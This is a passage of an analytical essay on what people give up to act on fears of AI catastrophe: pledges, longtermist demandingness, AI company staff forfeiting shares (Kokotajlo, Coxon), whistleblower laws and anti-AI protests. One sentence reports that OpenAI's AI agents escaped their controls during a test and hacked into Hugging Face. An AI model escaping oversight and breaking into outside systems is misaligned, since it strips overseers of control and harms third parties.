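Recording donations is optional, so some pledgers who record nothing may still be giving. But a very small survey of these pledgers found little evidence that most of them were. When a critic raised this in an online discussion, Giving What We Can replied that it had no reliable estimate of how many people fulfil the pledge. In its *2025 Impact evaluation*, the organisation reported that people drop out faster than it had previously estimated, but that those who stay give more over time.

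Whitfield estimated that the average pledger gives about $100,000 between pledging and retirement, after allowing for people who stop. Pledgers' own answers suggest that they would have given about two-thirds of that money without Giving What We Can. It is hard for people to know what they would have done otherwise, but the answers suggest that the pledge attracts many who were already generous.

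The pledge also doesn't require anyone to fund existential risk reduction, and a pledger can give everything to malaria nets. In the 2024 survey, 35 per cent of respondents rated AI risk a top priority and 30 per cent said the same of global health and poverty. On average, respondents thought the movement should devote about 35 per cent of its resources to longtermist causes, including global catastrophic risks. The average was 39 per cent among highly engaged members and 30 per cent among less engaged members.

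These are opinions about where money should go, and actual donations may differ. Pledgers gave more than $50 million in 2024, according to Giving What We Can's *August News* (2025). If they had divided it as the survey respondents wished, roughly $17.5 million would have gone to longtermist causes.

### Whether a new career is still a sacrifice

Effective altruists also ask people to change careers. The advice organisation 80,000 Hours is named after the approximate number of hours in a working life. For most people, those hours are worth far more than their savings. Career changes are harder to count than pledges because people can change jobs without signing anything.

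The cost of taking a safety job depends on what the person would otherwise have earned. Large AI companies have advertised safety research jobs at several hundred thousand dollars a year, while universities and charities usually pay much less. A software engineer who leaves a $400,000 job for a $150,000 one at a safety charity gives up $250,000 a year, more than six times what the 10 per cent pledge would have cost. A philosophy graduate who would otherwise have earned $60,000 gains $90,000 a year from the same job.

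People who move into the field also take risks that aren't reflected in their salaries. They may spend a year retraining and then fail to find work, or depend on a grant from one of a few donors. FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's company and one of the largest of these donors, collapsed in November 2022, and people who had planned their careers around its money had to look for other funding.

The impartial case for the work depends on how many lives it saves, not on how much workers sacrifice, so good pay does not weaken it. But a well-paid post attracts people who would not have come for the argument alone, so taking one is weak evidence of moral commitment. Good pay also gives staff a financial reason to keep believing that their work is necessary. And because it attracts more applicants, each person hired makes less difference, since the employer could have hired the next candidate instead.

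### No natural stopping point

A donor who has given away 10 per cent can repeat the calculation. The next $4,800 would save about as many lives as the last, so the reason to give it is just as strong. The same reasoning applies until the donor is so poor or tired that giving more now would mean doing less later. Many philosophers think a moral theory can't be right if it requires this much, an argument known as the demandingness objection. The objection is older than effective altruism. Critics have made it ever since Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people should go on relieving suffering until they would have to sacrifice something of comparable moral importance.

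*The Tyranny of Existential Risk* (2024), an essay from the blog Spiral Progress, argues that the prospect of extinction takes the moral demand on people from "severe to nearly crippling". Hardly any use of a person's time other than reducing that risk looks justifiable when a vast future is at stake. Doubt barely lessens the demand, because someone who is 99.999 per cent sure that the vast future is an illusion still has to count one hundred-thousandth of its enormous value. The same reasoning could also require people to harm others if doing so lowered the risk of extinction by a tiny fraction of a per cent.

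One reply is that morality lets people give their own lives extra weight. Suppose a person may count their own life as much as 1,000 strangers' lives. They then have no duty to die to lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion, since that would save only eight of the people alive today in expectation. But if a trillion future people are included, the expected number saved rises to 1,008, and the person would have a duty to die. A large enough future population can override any fixed amount of extra weight.

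A cap on the total sacrifice gives firmer protection. One version limits each person to a fair share, what they would have to give if everyone did their part. Giving What We Can calculates that if the richest 1 per cent of people gave a tenth of their income, they would raise $3.6 trillion, of which about $305 billion would cover its proposals for pandemics, nuclear security and AI safety. On those figures, a fair share for these three risks is less than 1 per cent of a rich person's income. But because most rich people are not giving, someone who stops at a fair share leaves the danger largely in place.

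The essay questions whether such limits can work, because even the common-sense view that it is good to save lives when possible seems to demand immense care for the far future. But an act can be good without being compulsory, like donating a kidney. Someone who accepts this can agree with every number in the calculation without being obliged to devote their whole life to the far future.

The appeal to opportunity relies on this distinction. Giving What We Can's page for new pledgers tells them how rich they are by world standards, how much good they could do and how many others have joined, and says little about duty. This probably makes the request more attractive, and it leaves people free to choose how much to give. The essay objects that heroism feels noble in the moment but much less so when it means devoting a lifetime to one cause. That is a good objection to asking for everything,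 but it hardly applies to asking for a tenth of someone's income.

### Asking taxpayers instead

Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument goes too far to guide a democratic government. Taken seriously, it could justify building sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, or paying scientists to abandon research that carries even a very small risk. To pay for such things, a government would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Most voters have only limited concern for whether future generations exist, so they would vote out any government that tried this.

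They argue that governments should instead use the same cost-benefit analysis as for road safety. This starts from how much people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life.

Shulman and Thornley combine published estimates to reach a risk of at least 17 per cent over the next century that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI will kill at least five billion people. For the average American, this means about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They propose measures such as developing better protective equipment, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens and funding AI safety research, which they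 expect to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The calculation counts only American lives:

| | Cautious assumptions | Assumptions they find more reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the risk of catastrophe over the decade | 0.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Annual discount on future benefits | 7% | 3% |
| Total benefit | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
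| Benefit per dollar spent | $1.62 | About $20 |

About 80 per cent of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the programme is worth its cost even to people who care nothing about their descendants. It would cost about $1,200 per American over the decade. Anyone who gave that sum alone would gain almost nothing from it, but a tax collects it from everyone, which prevents free riding within the country.

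The weakest number is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like this one and agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. That is a plausible judgement, but still only a judgement. On the cautious assumptions, the programme is not worthwhile if the true reduction is below about 0.06 percentage points.

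Their figures also create a problem for donors who care only about people now alive. Cutting the risk of at least five billion deaths by 0.1 percentage points saves at least five million lives in expectation, at up to $80,000 each. With a cut of 0.5 percentage points, the cost per life falls to at most $16,000, which is still more than three times the $4,800 it costs GiveWell's charities to save a life. To prefer funding existential risk reduction, such a donor has to find projects much more cost-effective than this programme's average. Otherwise, the case for funding it depends on counting the interests of future generations.

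Shulman and Thornley believe that cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the extreme version, and that longtermists should commit to it in politics. Private persuasion could then raise the public's willingness to pay for extras such as refuges. Their case is convincing about what governments should spend, since $40 billion a year is more than 2,000 times the $17.5 million that pledgers might provide. It is less convincing about what voters will reward, since American voters in Healy and Malhotra's study gave presidents no credit for disaster preparedness. It also does not settle how much someone who accepts the longtermist argument should give privately.

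### Burnout, departures and FTX

A person who believes that each extra hour of work saves lives has a reason to feel guilty about every evening off. Effective altruists often answer that rest is useful because exhausted people achieve less. *The Tyranny of Existential Risk* criticises this argument as bleak because it turns friendship and love into ways of staying productive. The argument is also weaker for someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years, because a holiday has less time to improve their work.

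It is uncertain how often this leads to burnout. The community's main surveys of its own health covered satisfaction, trust and engagement, and people who had burned out and left were unlikely to answer. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, by Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, reports a survey of 398 people around the end of 2023. Of these, 39 per cent were less engaged than a year before and 29 per cent were more so. The reasons for dissatisfaction that people most often rated very important were the choice of causes, the leadership, a lack of diversity and scandals. Exhaustion was not among the common themes, but the question was about the community rather than respondents' own health.

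FTX was the largest of the scandals. Bankman-Fried had been the movement's most famous example of "earning to give", taking a lucrative job in order to donate the money. In December 2022, the month after FTX collapsed, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed members and found that their satisfaction had fallen slightly. About half of respondents now had concerns about the community and its norms, its leaders, or the organisations that coordinate it.

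A year later, average satisfaction had fallen slightly further, from 6.99 to 6.77 out of 10. Most respondents still trusted the three leading organisations in the survey, though they trusted the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs many of the movement's events, much less than the other two. Thirty-one per cent had stopped using the name "effective altruism" but still promoted its ideas or projects. Only 4.3 per cent had stopped working on all of the movement's projects, and 2.5 per cent had stopped donating to them. The true figures are probably higher, again because people who had left were less likely to respond.

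The damage to recruitment may have been greater. New pledges in 2023 were about half the earlier annual rate, which Whitfield attributes partly to slower growth across the movement and partly to Giving What We Can's own strategy. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building Sustainable Momentum* reports moderate falls in engagement with its programmes in 2023 and 2024, followed by growth of 20 to 25 per cent in 2025. The timing is consistent with an effect of FTX's collapse, but the declines could have come from the scandal, the loss of FTX's money or other causes. Newcomers may have been more affected because they were still deciding whether to trust the people making the moral argument, whereas existing members had already accepted it and it does not depend on Bankman-Fried's honesty.

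### Who responds to the argument

Anyone who earns more than about $65,000 a year after tax is in the richest 1 per cent of the world's population, a group of roughly 80 million people. Giving What We Can has about one pledger for every 7,000 people in that group. It hopes eventually to reach a million, fewer than half the number of people who signed the Freeze petition.

The calculation works best on people who were already inclined to give and don't mind acting alone. They don't need a crowd or an enemy to motivate them, and they have more reason to give when others give less, because the best projects still lack money. The calculation can produce what Granovetter calls instigators, who act before anyone else does, but it is much less effective with conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do.

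The moral argument does not persuade other people because they reject its premises. Many believe that they owe more to their families and compatriots than to strangers, or that nobody loses anything if future people never exist. Effective altruists themselves disagree about the far future. When Pedersen and Moss asked them whether effects on the very long term matter most, answers clustered at both ends of the scale. A larger estimate of the future population will not persuade anyone who gives future people no weight, but they may still support Shulman and Thornley's programme for their own safety.

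A third group accepts the argument, signs the pledge and then seems to drift away. The Plowshares activists lived with people who would notice if they gave up, whereas a pledger can stop donating without anyone knowing. People who move from a trial pledge to the full one are much more likely to keep it than the average pledger. The trial may teach them the habit of giving, or those who disliked giving may have dropped out before promising 10 per cent of their income for the rest of their careers.

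## AI company staff who gave up shares or jobs

Some people who worry about extinction work for companies building advanced AI. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and at least two of his colleagues have taken the 10 per cent pledge. But an employee who decides that the work is too dangerous may have to give up far more than a tenth of a salary, because AI companies pay their staff partly in shares.

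### Pay that people lose by leaving

Shares usually vest (become the employee's own) in batches over several years, and staying until they vest pays more if the company's value grows. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. It was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market that November, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). An employee with $100,000 of unvested shares in February would have had about $340,000 at stake by November, ignoring dilution from newly issued shares. A company's value tends to rise as its AI becomes more capable, so employees give up more money by leaving at a time when they may have more reason to worry.

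Vested shares can be hard to sell too. Anthropic first let current and former employees sell some in February 2026, up to a total of $6 billion. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that after the company went public, many of its 5,300 employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until the following spring. Restrictions like these normally apply to former employees as well, so they don't penalise resigning. But people whose savings are mostly in one company's shares will lose money if their warnings drive the price down.

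Owning shares also makes an employee's warning harder to believe. Saying that AI could kill everyone implies that the employer's product is extremely powerful, so sceptics suspect employees who say this of advertising it. They have less reason to suspect someone who has given up their shares.

### The agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue human goals) at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He left in April 2024 because he had lost trust in its leaders' ability to manage superintelligent systems, according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that the agreement banned them from ever criticising the company and from revealing that the agreement existed. Staff who refused to sign could lose vested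 shares, which they had already earned by working there.

Kokotajlo refused. In a discussion on the online forum LessWrong about rewarding him for this, he estimated that the equity he had given up was worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He clarified that he meant giving up $85 for every $15 the family kept. The New York Times later put the shares at about $1.7 million. Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI but not to reveal its secrets, because he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. He said he didn't yet know what he wanted to say, or whether the sacrifice had been worth it.

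Another forum user asked whether Kokotajlo could have done more good by keeping the shares and donating the money. GiveWell's recommended charities save a life for $4,800, so $1.7 million would save about 350 people. To match that in expectation, counting only the eight billion people now alive, his freedom to speak would have to lower the risk of extinction by about one in 23 million. Nobody can tell whether it did. One person replied that promising not to criticise a leading AI company should rule a person out of leadership in AI safety. If so, Kokotajlo would have lost much of his future influence, as well as his right to speak, by signing.

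The refusal had a clearer effect on OpenAI's contracts. People who had signed the exit agreement could not admit that it existed, so only someone who had not signed could talk about it openly. After Vox's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares and was already fixing its exit paperwork. He invited former employees who had signed the old agreements to contact him. Within days, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel vested shares, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it.

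The new policy covered Kokotajlo's vested shares, so he probably kept them. His refusal was still a costly signal, because he expected to lose the money when he refused. It was also unusually effective for something one person did alone. The agreement embarrassed OpenAI once it became public, and the company could drop it without slowing its research. An employee who wants a company to stop training a new model is asking for a much larger concession.

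### Jacob Coxon's four months at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for about three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

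The next day, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reported that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. He said that staff had to stay for six months before any shares vested, so he left with none. On a typical four-year schedule, four months' work earns one-twelfth of the promised shares. Coxon would have lost the twelfth he had worked for, and he gave up the chance to earn the rest. If he had waited two more months, his first shares would have vested shortly before Anthropic went public.

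He still owned shares in OpenAI, though, and has not said how many. This weakened his claim to independence, because he still gained from a rival's success after giving up his stake in Anthropic's. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He was giving his judgement of where the industry was heading and had no misconduct to reveal, although the headline called him a whistleblower.

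At Stanford University on 9 November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked Coxon why he had kept the OpenAI shares. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money", but said "I like money, bro", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He added that he would donate the money if he thought it would change anything. After people ridiculed him on social media, he reversed his position within days and pledged the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations. The Standard carried AFP's report of the pledge on 19 November. He has not yet fulfilled the pledge or named the organisations, and OpenAI does not expect to join the stock market until 2027.

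The ridicule shows that a partial sacrifice can draw attention to what a person keeps. An employee who resigns without mentioning money may never have to explain their finances, but Coxon's loss of his Anthropic shares had become part of his story, so people could reasonably ask about his other shares. His eventual pledge is a weaker signal than an earlier one would have been, because by then it also relieved his embarrassment.

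### Whether the cost explains the attention

Coxon's post had already passed 115 million views when Mills reported that Coxon had given up shares, so that loss can't explain how the warning first spread, though readers already knew he had left a job at one of the world's leading AI companies.

Earlier resignations also suggest that what people gave up mattered less than other things in drawing an audience. Kokotajlo had put most of his family's wealth at risk but drew a far smaller audience. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research and was more senior than Coxon, resigned with a letter saying "the world is in peril", as Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reported. His letter was much vaguer than Coxon's about what would happen and when. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week, but her complaint was about advertising in ChatGPT rather than extinction.

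A better explanation is that this time senior people still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. The most prominent was Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science. He wrote that Coxon was correct, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Companies can dismiss someone who leaves as disgruntled or badly informed, but it is harder to dismiss the person they employ to work on the problem.

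The timing probably helped as well. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their controls during a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Readers in September had this recent example of an AI system doing something its makers did not intend, which readers of Sharma's February letter lacked.

The lost shares may have mattered more once the story had people's attention. Coxon could answer the charge that he was promoting AI companies by saying, as he told Mills, that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. Without that answer, the story might have turned into an argument about his motives sooner than it did.

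### What company heads did that September

Hubinger's reply names Coxon, so it was a direct response to him. The responses from company heads are harder to attribute. On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing independent evaluations, more coordination between AI companies, and international cooperation. The timing fits a response to Coxon, and Asianet Newsable's *Now, A Google AI Researcher Quits* reports that the debate picked up after the resignation. But the essay took its theme, and most of its title, from an employees' letter that Anthropic had endorsed in July, so Amodei may have brought forward or sharpened an argument he already meant to make.

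Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer SpaceX, then backed Amodei. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026) says Amodei's call prompted their agreement, so any influence Coxon had on them was indirect. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, also endorsed the essay, but he had already called for testing and industry standards in July. US President Donald Trump dismissed fears of catastrophic AI as overblown.

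Coxon more plausibly deserves credit for the publicity. *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the days after his post and grew further when the chief executives spoke (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). PauseAI, a protest group, also grew after his warning. A company head who already favoured a slower pace could say so more easily that week than in August, because the subject was in the news and competitors were under the same pressure.

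Coxon said at Stanford that the AI companies talk about slowing down only to appease their employees and avoid a mass exodus. He offered no evidence, and nobody outside the companies can check the claim. If he is right, the risk of losing staff affects what executives say, but not yet how fast they build AI.

### A letter that the employers endorsed

That July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, had more than 1,100 signatures from employees of AI companies, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies. Employees who sign a letter their employer agrees with have little reason to fear dismissal, and might even please a manager. Unlike the physicists who signed the 1985 pledge to refuse Star Wars money, these employees gave up no income.

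In an earlier letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Their anonymity is some evidence of how risky they thought it was to speak, but it also makes their testimony less persuasive because outsiders can't check who they are.

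Signing a public list requires little sacrifice, but 1,100 names can still show a worried engineer who would act only if many others did that many colleagues share the worry. The list gives little evidence of how many would refuse an assignment or resign. Even if every signer had worked at Anthropic, they would have been only about a fifth of its workforce in November.

Employees who signed before their companies endorsed the letter took more risk than those who signed afterwards, but the total number of signatories includes both. If a company has endorsed the letter, an employee who later objects to a rushed release can cite it, which is safer than raising a new complaint. This only helps if the letter contains commitments specific enough for the company to break.

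### Leaving or staying

Hubinger and Coxon agree that AI could kill everyone but disagree about what an employee who believes this should do. Stanciuc (2026) summarises Coxon's reasoning in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers can see the danger but carry on because each believes that a competitor will move faster if they stop. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

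The companies face a collective action problem of their own. If each would slow down provided the others did, staff who keep working because of the race help to keep it going. Coxon concluded in November that only political action would slow the companies and that there was not enough time for safety research. On that view, employees contribute most by testifying publicly, and their testimony is more credible once they no longer depend on the industry.

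The best argument for staying is that somebody has to work out how to make AI systems safe, and the most capable systems are inside the companies. If a careful researcher leaves, the employer will hire another, who may care less about the danger and be less willing to object. Someone who stays can also influence decisions before outsiders hear of them. Coxon said at Stanford that he was not convinced he would have had less impact by staying and doing safety research, and he did not rule out going back.

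He had a stronger case for leaving than Hubinger would, because pretraining research makes models more capable. By resigning, he at least stopped contributing to what he considered dangerous. Bilal Chughtai, who announced later that September that he had left Google DeepMind, had been working on safety and alignment, so his departure took away work that he thought the world needed more of. For both men the direct effect was small because somebody else could take their place, as with the Star Wars grants, and this weakens the argument for staying as well as the argument for leaving.

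Hubinger's example also shows that people can sometimes speak frankly without resigning. But Anthropic presents itself as unusually cautious, and staff elsewhere may have less freedom. Hubinger was also replying to a resignation that had already made the subject news, and without that coverage the same words might have reached only other researchers.

Unvested shares, like good pay, can bias an employee's judgement towards staying. Some employees also have an altruistic reason to stay, because they plan to donate. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which WFTV valued at $112 billion when the company went public. That could pay for a great deal of safety research, but people who expect to do good with their shares also have a reason to want the company to grow.

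Leaving does not always slow AI development, either. Former OpenAI researchers who cited concerns about its governance founded Anthropic, which is now one of the companies that Coxon accuses of racing. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic soon afterwards. People who move to a competitor may improve its behaviour, but they usually give up much less than those who leave the industry, as Coxon did.

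The strongest evidence of employees' power comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days. The employees risked little by making the threat, because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. They were also protecting their own money, because a planned sale of staff shares was in doubt while Altman was gone. Most of them wanted the company to carry on, whereas employees who threatened to leave unless a company slowed down would be putting both their jobs and their share money at risk.

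Nothing similar had happened by mid-November 2026. Speaking at Stanford, Coxon said the companies were trying to prevent a mass exodus. Ten days later he joined protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters and said the company should refuse to let its models build their own successors. His resignation may have made others more willing to leave, but people can take months to plan a resignation, and many would wait until their shares had vested or they could sell them.

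### Making it cheaper to speak

The *Right to Warn* letter asked companies for four commitments. They should not enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or retaliate for such criticism by withholding vested pay. They should set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and they should support a culture of open criticism. They should not punish staff who went public with their concerns after those channels failed. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

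California addressed part of this in a law signed in September 2025. Since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models may not retaliate against certain employees who tell the authorities or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and does not extend to posts on social media. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

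US senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect workers across the AI industry who report violations of the law or a failure to respond to a serious danger. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

These measures would have done little for Coxon. He was a pretraining researcher, he had seen no compromise on safety, and he addressed the public instead of a regulator. He also resigned by choice, so he had no retaliation to sue over, and neither measure requires an employer to give departing staff their unvested shares. The measures are much more useful to someone who finds a concealed test result and wants to keep their job after reporting it.

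Lawyers and charities have tried to reduce some of the remaining risks for workers who speak out. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig represented the *Right to Warn* group for free. Psst, a non-profit, lets technology workers save their concerns in encrypted form, and its lawyers can connect people from the same company who have reported similar concerns. A worker can therefore find out whether others would speak out before taking that risk.

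simeon_c wanted funders to go further and repay some of what Kokotajlo had lost, to encourage others to refuse such agreements. A commenter replied that paying for a lawsuit might do more, since a court ruling against OpenAI's terms would protect every former employee, including those who had never heard of the fund. It would also avoid letting the company keep the shares while donors covered the loss. OpenAI's retreat removed the immediate need for either, but nobody has a similar remedy for unvested shares, which employees generally agree to lose when they leave.

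Full compensation would also make a resignation weaker evidence of sincerity. If a fund had promised to replace Coxon's shares, he could not have offered their loss as a reason to believe him, and critics could have said that the fund was paying for his opinions. This matters most when someone who resigns asks people to trust a judgement about the future. An employee with documents that others can check has much less need to prove sincerity, so donors could cover legal bills and lost pay without weakening the evidence.

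## Protests against AI companies: marches, blockades and hunger strikes

Most people who fear advanced AI don't work for an AI company, so they can't protest by resigning or giving up unvested shares. They can still spend a Saturday marching, risk a criminal record by joining a blockade, or go on hunger strike, and a small number have done so.

PauseAI, Stop AI and Pull the Plug appear repeatedly in these protests. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). The group wants to halt development of the most advanced AI, and it does not allow direct action such as blockades. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes how Guido Reichstadter, a veteran of climate protests, met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI and found that he also wanted to use civil resistance. The two helped to found Stop AI, a loose group in the San Francisco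 area that demands a permanent international ban. Pull the Plug, which began in Britain around the start of 2026, interrupts industry events.

### Marches and sign-ups

A march takes most people an afternoon. In February 2026, PauseAI and Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the crowd at about 300 at its peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. A PauseAI protest the previous summer drew a few dozen. In March, nearly 200 people marched on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*, and an organiser claimed it was the biggest AI safety protest the United States had seen. PauseAI's next London march, in November, drew "hundreds", according to Yeni Şafak's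 *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

These crowds are very small. The 1982 rally against nuclear weapons in New York was at least 2,500 times as large as the February march.

Interest grew much faster than attendance, though. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a repost of a Guardian article, reports that volunteer sign-ups to PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face. Sign-ups reached 681 in the week of Jacob Coxon's warning. PauseAI's protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week may have brought in some of these volunteers, but the timing suggests that most were reacting to the news.

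Signing up takes a minute and commits nobody to anything, so it is closer to a Freeze signature than to a march. If the November crowd was still in the hundreds, most of the autumn's recruits either lived elsewhere or stayed at home. Some people gave up more. Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher, suspended his doctorate at Oxford to run PauseAI's British branch, and PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, said many existing volunteers had suddenly decided to give it far more of their time.

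### Getting thrown out of a dinner

Pull the Plug asks its members to take slightly bolder action. In September 2026, one of them stood on a chair at an AI conference in London and made a speech until staff removed her. The video got 153,000 likes on Instagram, and the Washington Post covered it. A few weeks later, members unfurled a banner at a hotel dinner where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak, and were wrestled out of the door.

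Neither action seems to have led to an arrest, so the protesters mainly endured embarrassment and some rough handling. One person got more attention than most marchers could expect. But likes are weak evidence that the clip changed anyone's mind, and people who already dislike AI companies probably watched it most.

One of those at the dinner was Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action before. She told the Guardian that she wanted to show people they didn't have to feel powerless. Nearly half of the people who volunteered to be infected with covid-19 for a vaccine trial gave a similar reason. Two of Emma's three companions had experience of activism, one in climate protests and the other in campaigning against nuclear weapons.

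### The blockade of OpenAI

On Saturday 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of them. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, police told them that they were on private property but could carry on protesting if they moved a few feet to the pavement. They could have gone home without a charge but, like the Greenham women who would not promise to keep the peace, they refused. Police arrested three people, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*.

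Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties, was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged her with four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot.

According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026), Kaufmyn's lawyer planned a necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. In California the defendant has to show, among other things, that there was an emergency, that the law offered no adequate alternative, and that a reasonable person would also have thought the act necessary. Kaufmyn's team subpoenaed Sam Altman to testify because he had once said that the worst outcome of AI was "lights out for all of us", but a judge quashed the subpoena. Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher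 at Berkeley, testified for her.

An expert like Russell can help a jury believe in the danger, but he can do much less to show that the other requirements of the necessity defence were met. The protesters had a lawful alternative a few feet away, and it is hard to argue that padlocking an office door at a weekend would have kept anyone from building a dangerous system. Climate protesters who plead necessity face the same difficulty, because the more global a danger is, the less one blockade can do to avert it.

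The jury found Kaufmyn guilty on every count. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail* reports that David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports her, said the jury had rejected the necessity defence. The judge later dismissed one charge, interfering with a business, on free-speech grounds. In June 2026 he sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, she could settle her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service.

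She went to jail on 14 August, apparently the first person sentenced to jail for protesting against AI. News reports described her as the first person jailed for such protests, but police had already booked Reichstadter in 2025 for allegedly breaking an order to keep away from OpenAI, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco*.

Kaufmyn's week in jail was short compared with the years that Just Stop Oil organisers received. She had expected about 30 days, and had already spent short periods in jail over nuclear disarmament and other causes. As a retired teacher, she also had no job to lose. This suggests that the same sentence would deter a 25-year-old software engineer far more.

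Going to jail brought her more publicity than the trial did. About 20 supporters came to her press conference on the morning she first appeared in court, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet that came in response to the group's email. When she was jailed, the Guardian covered it and news sites in India and Britain followed, several quoting Krueger's suggestion that history might remember her as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". Parks's arrest in 1955 led to a bus boycott within days because Black organisations in Montgomery were ready to call one, whereas Stop AI had no comparable organisations behind it.

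Others have since risked arrest. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026 before police removed them. On 19 November, the day Anthropic went public, Stop AI members sat down in front of its doors. Police took four of them to a station and cited them, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. Coxon and other former AI company researchers had joined a separate rally there earlier that day. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest* reports more than 100 protesters, so only a few per cent were arrested.

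### Thirty days without food

Reichstadter, a 45-year-old father of two, stopped eating after dinner on 31 August 2025 and began sitting outside Anthropic's headquarters the next day. He wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge the danger and call for an end to the AI race. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI safety researcher, began a similar hunger strike with Denys Sheremet outside Google DeepMind in London.

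The San Francisco Standard (2025) described a video call in which Reichstadter and Sheremet compared tactics and consoled each other. Reichstadter, who was living on water, vitamins and electrolytes and had fasted for two weeks over climate change in 2022, also coached the younger Sheremet on what to take. Like members of a Plowshares household, though there were only two of them and they were on different continents, they made something that looks mad to passers-by feel normal to each other.

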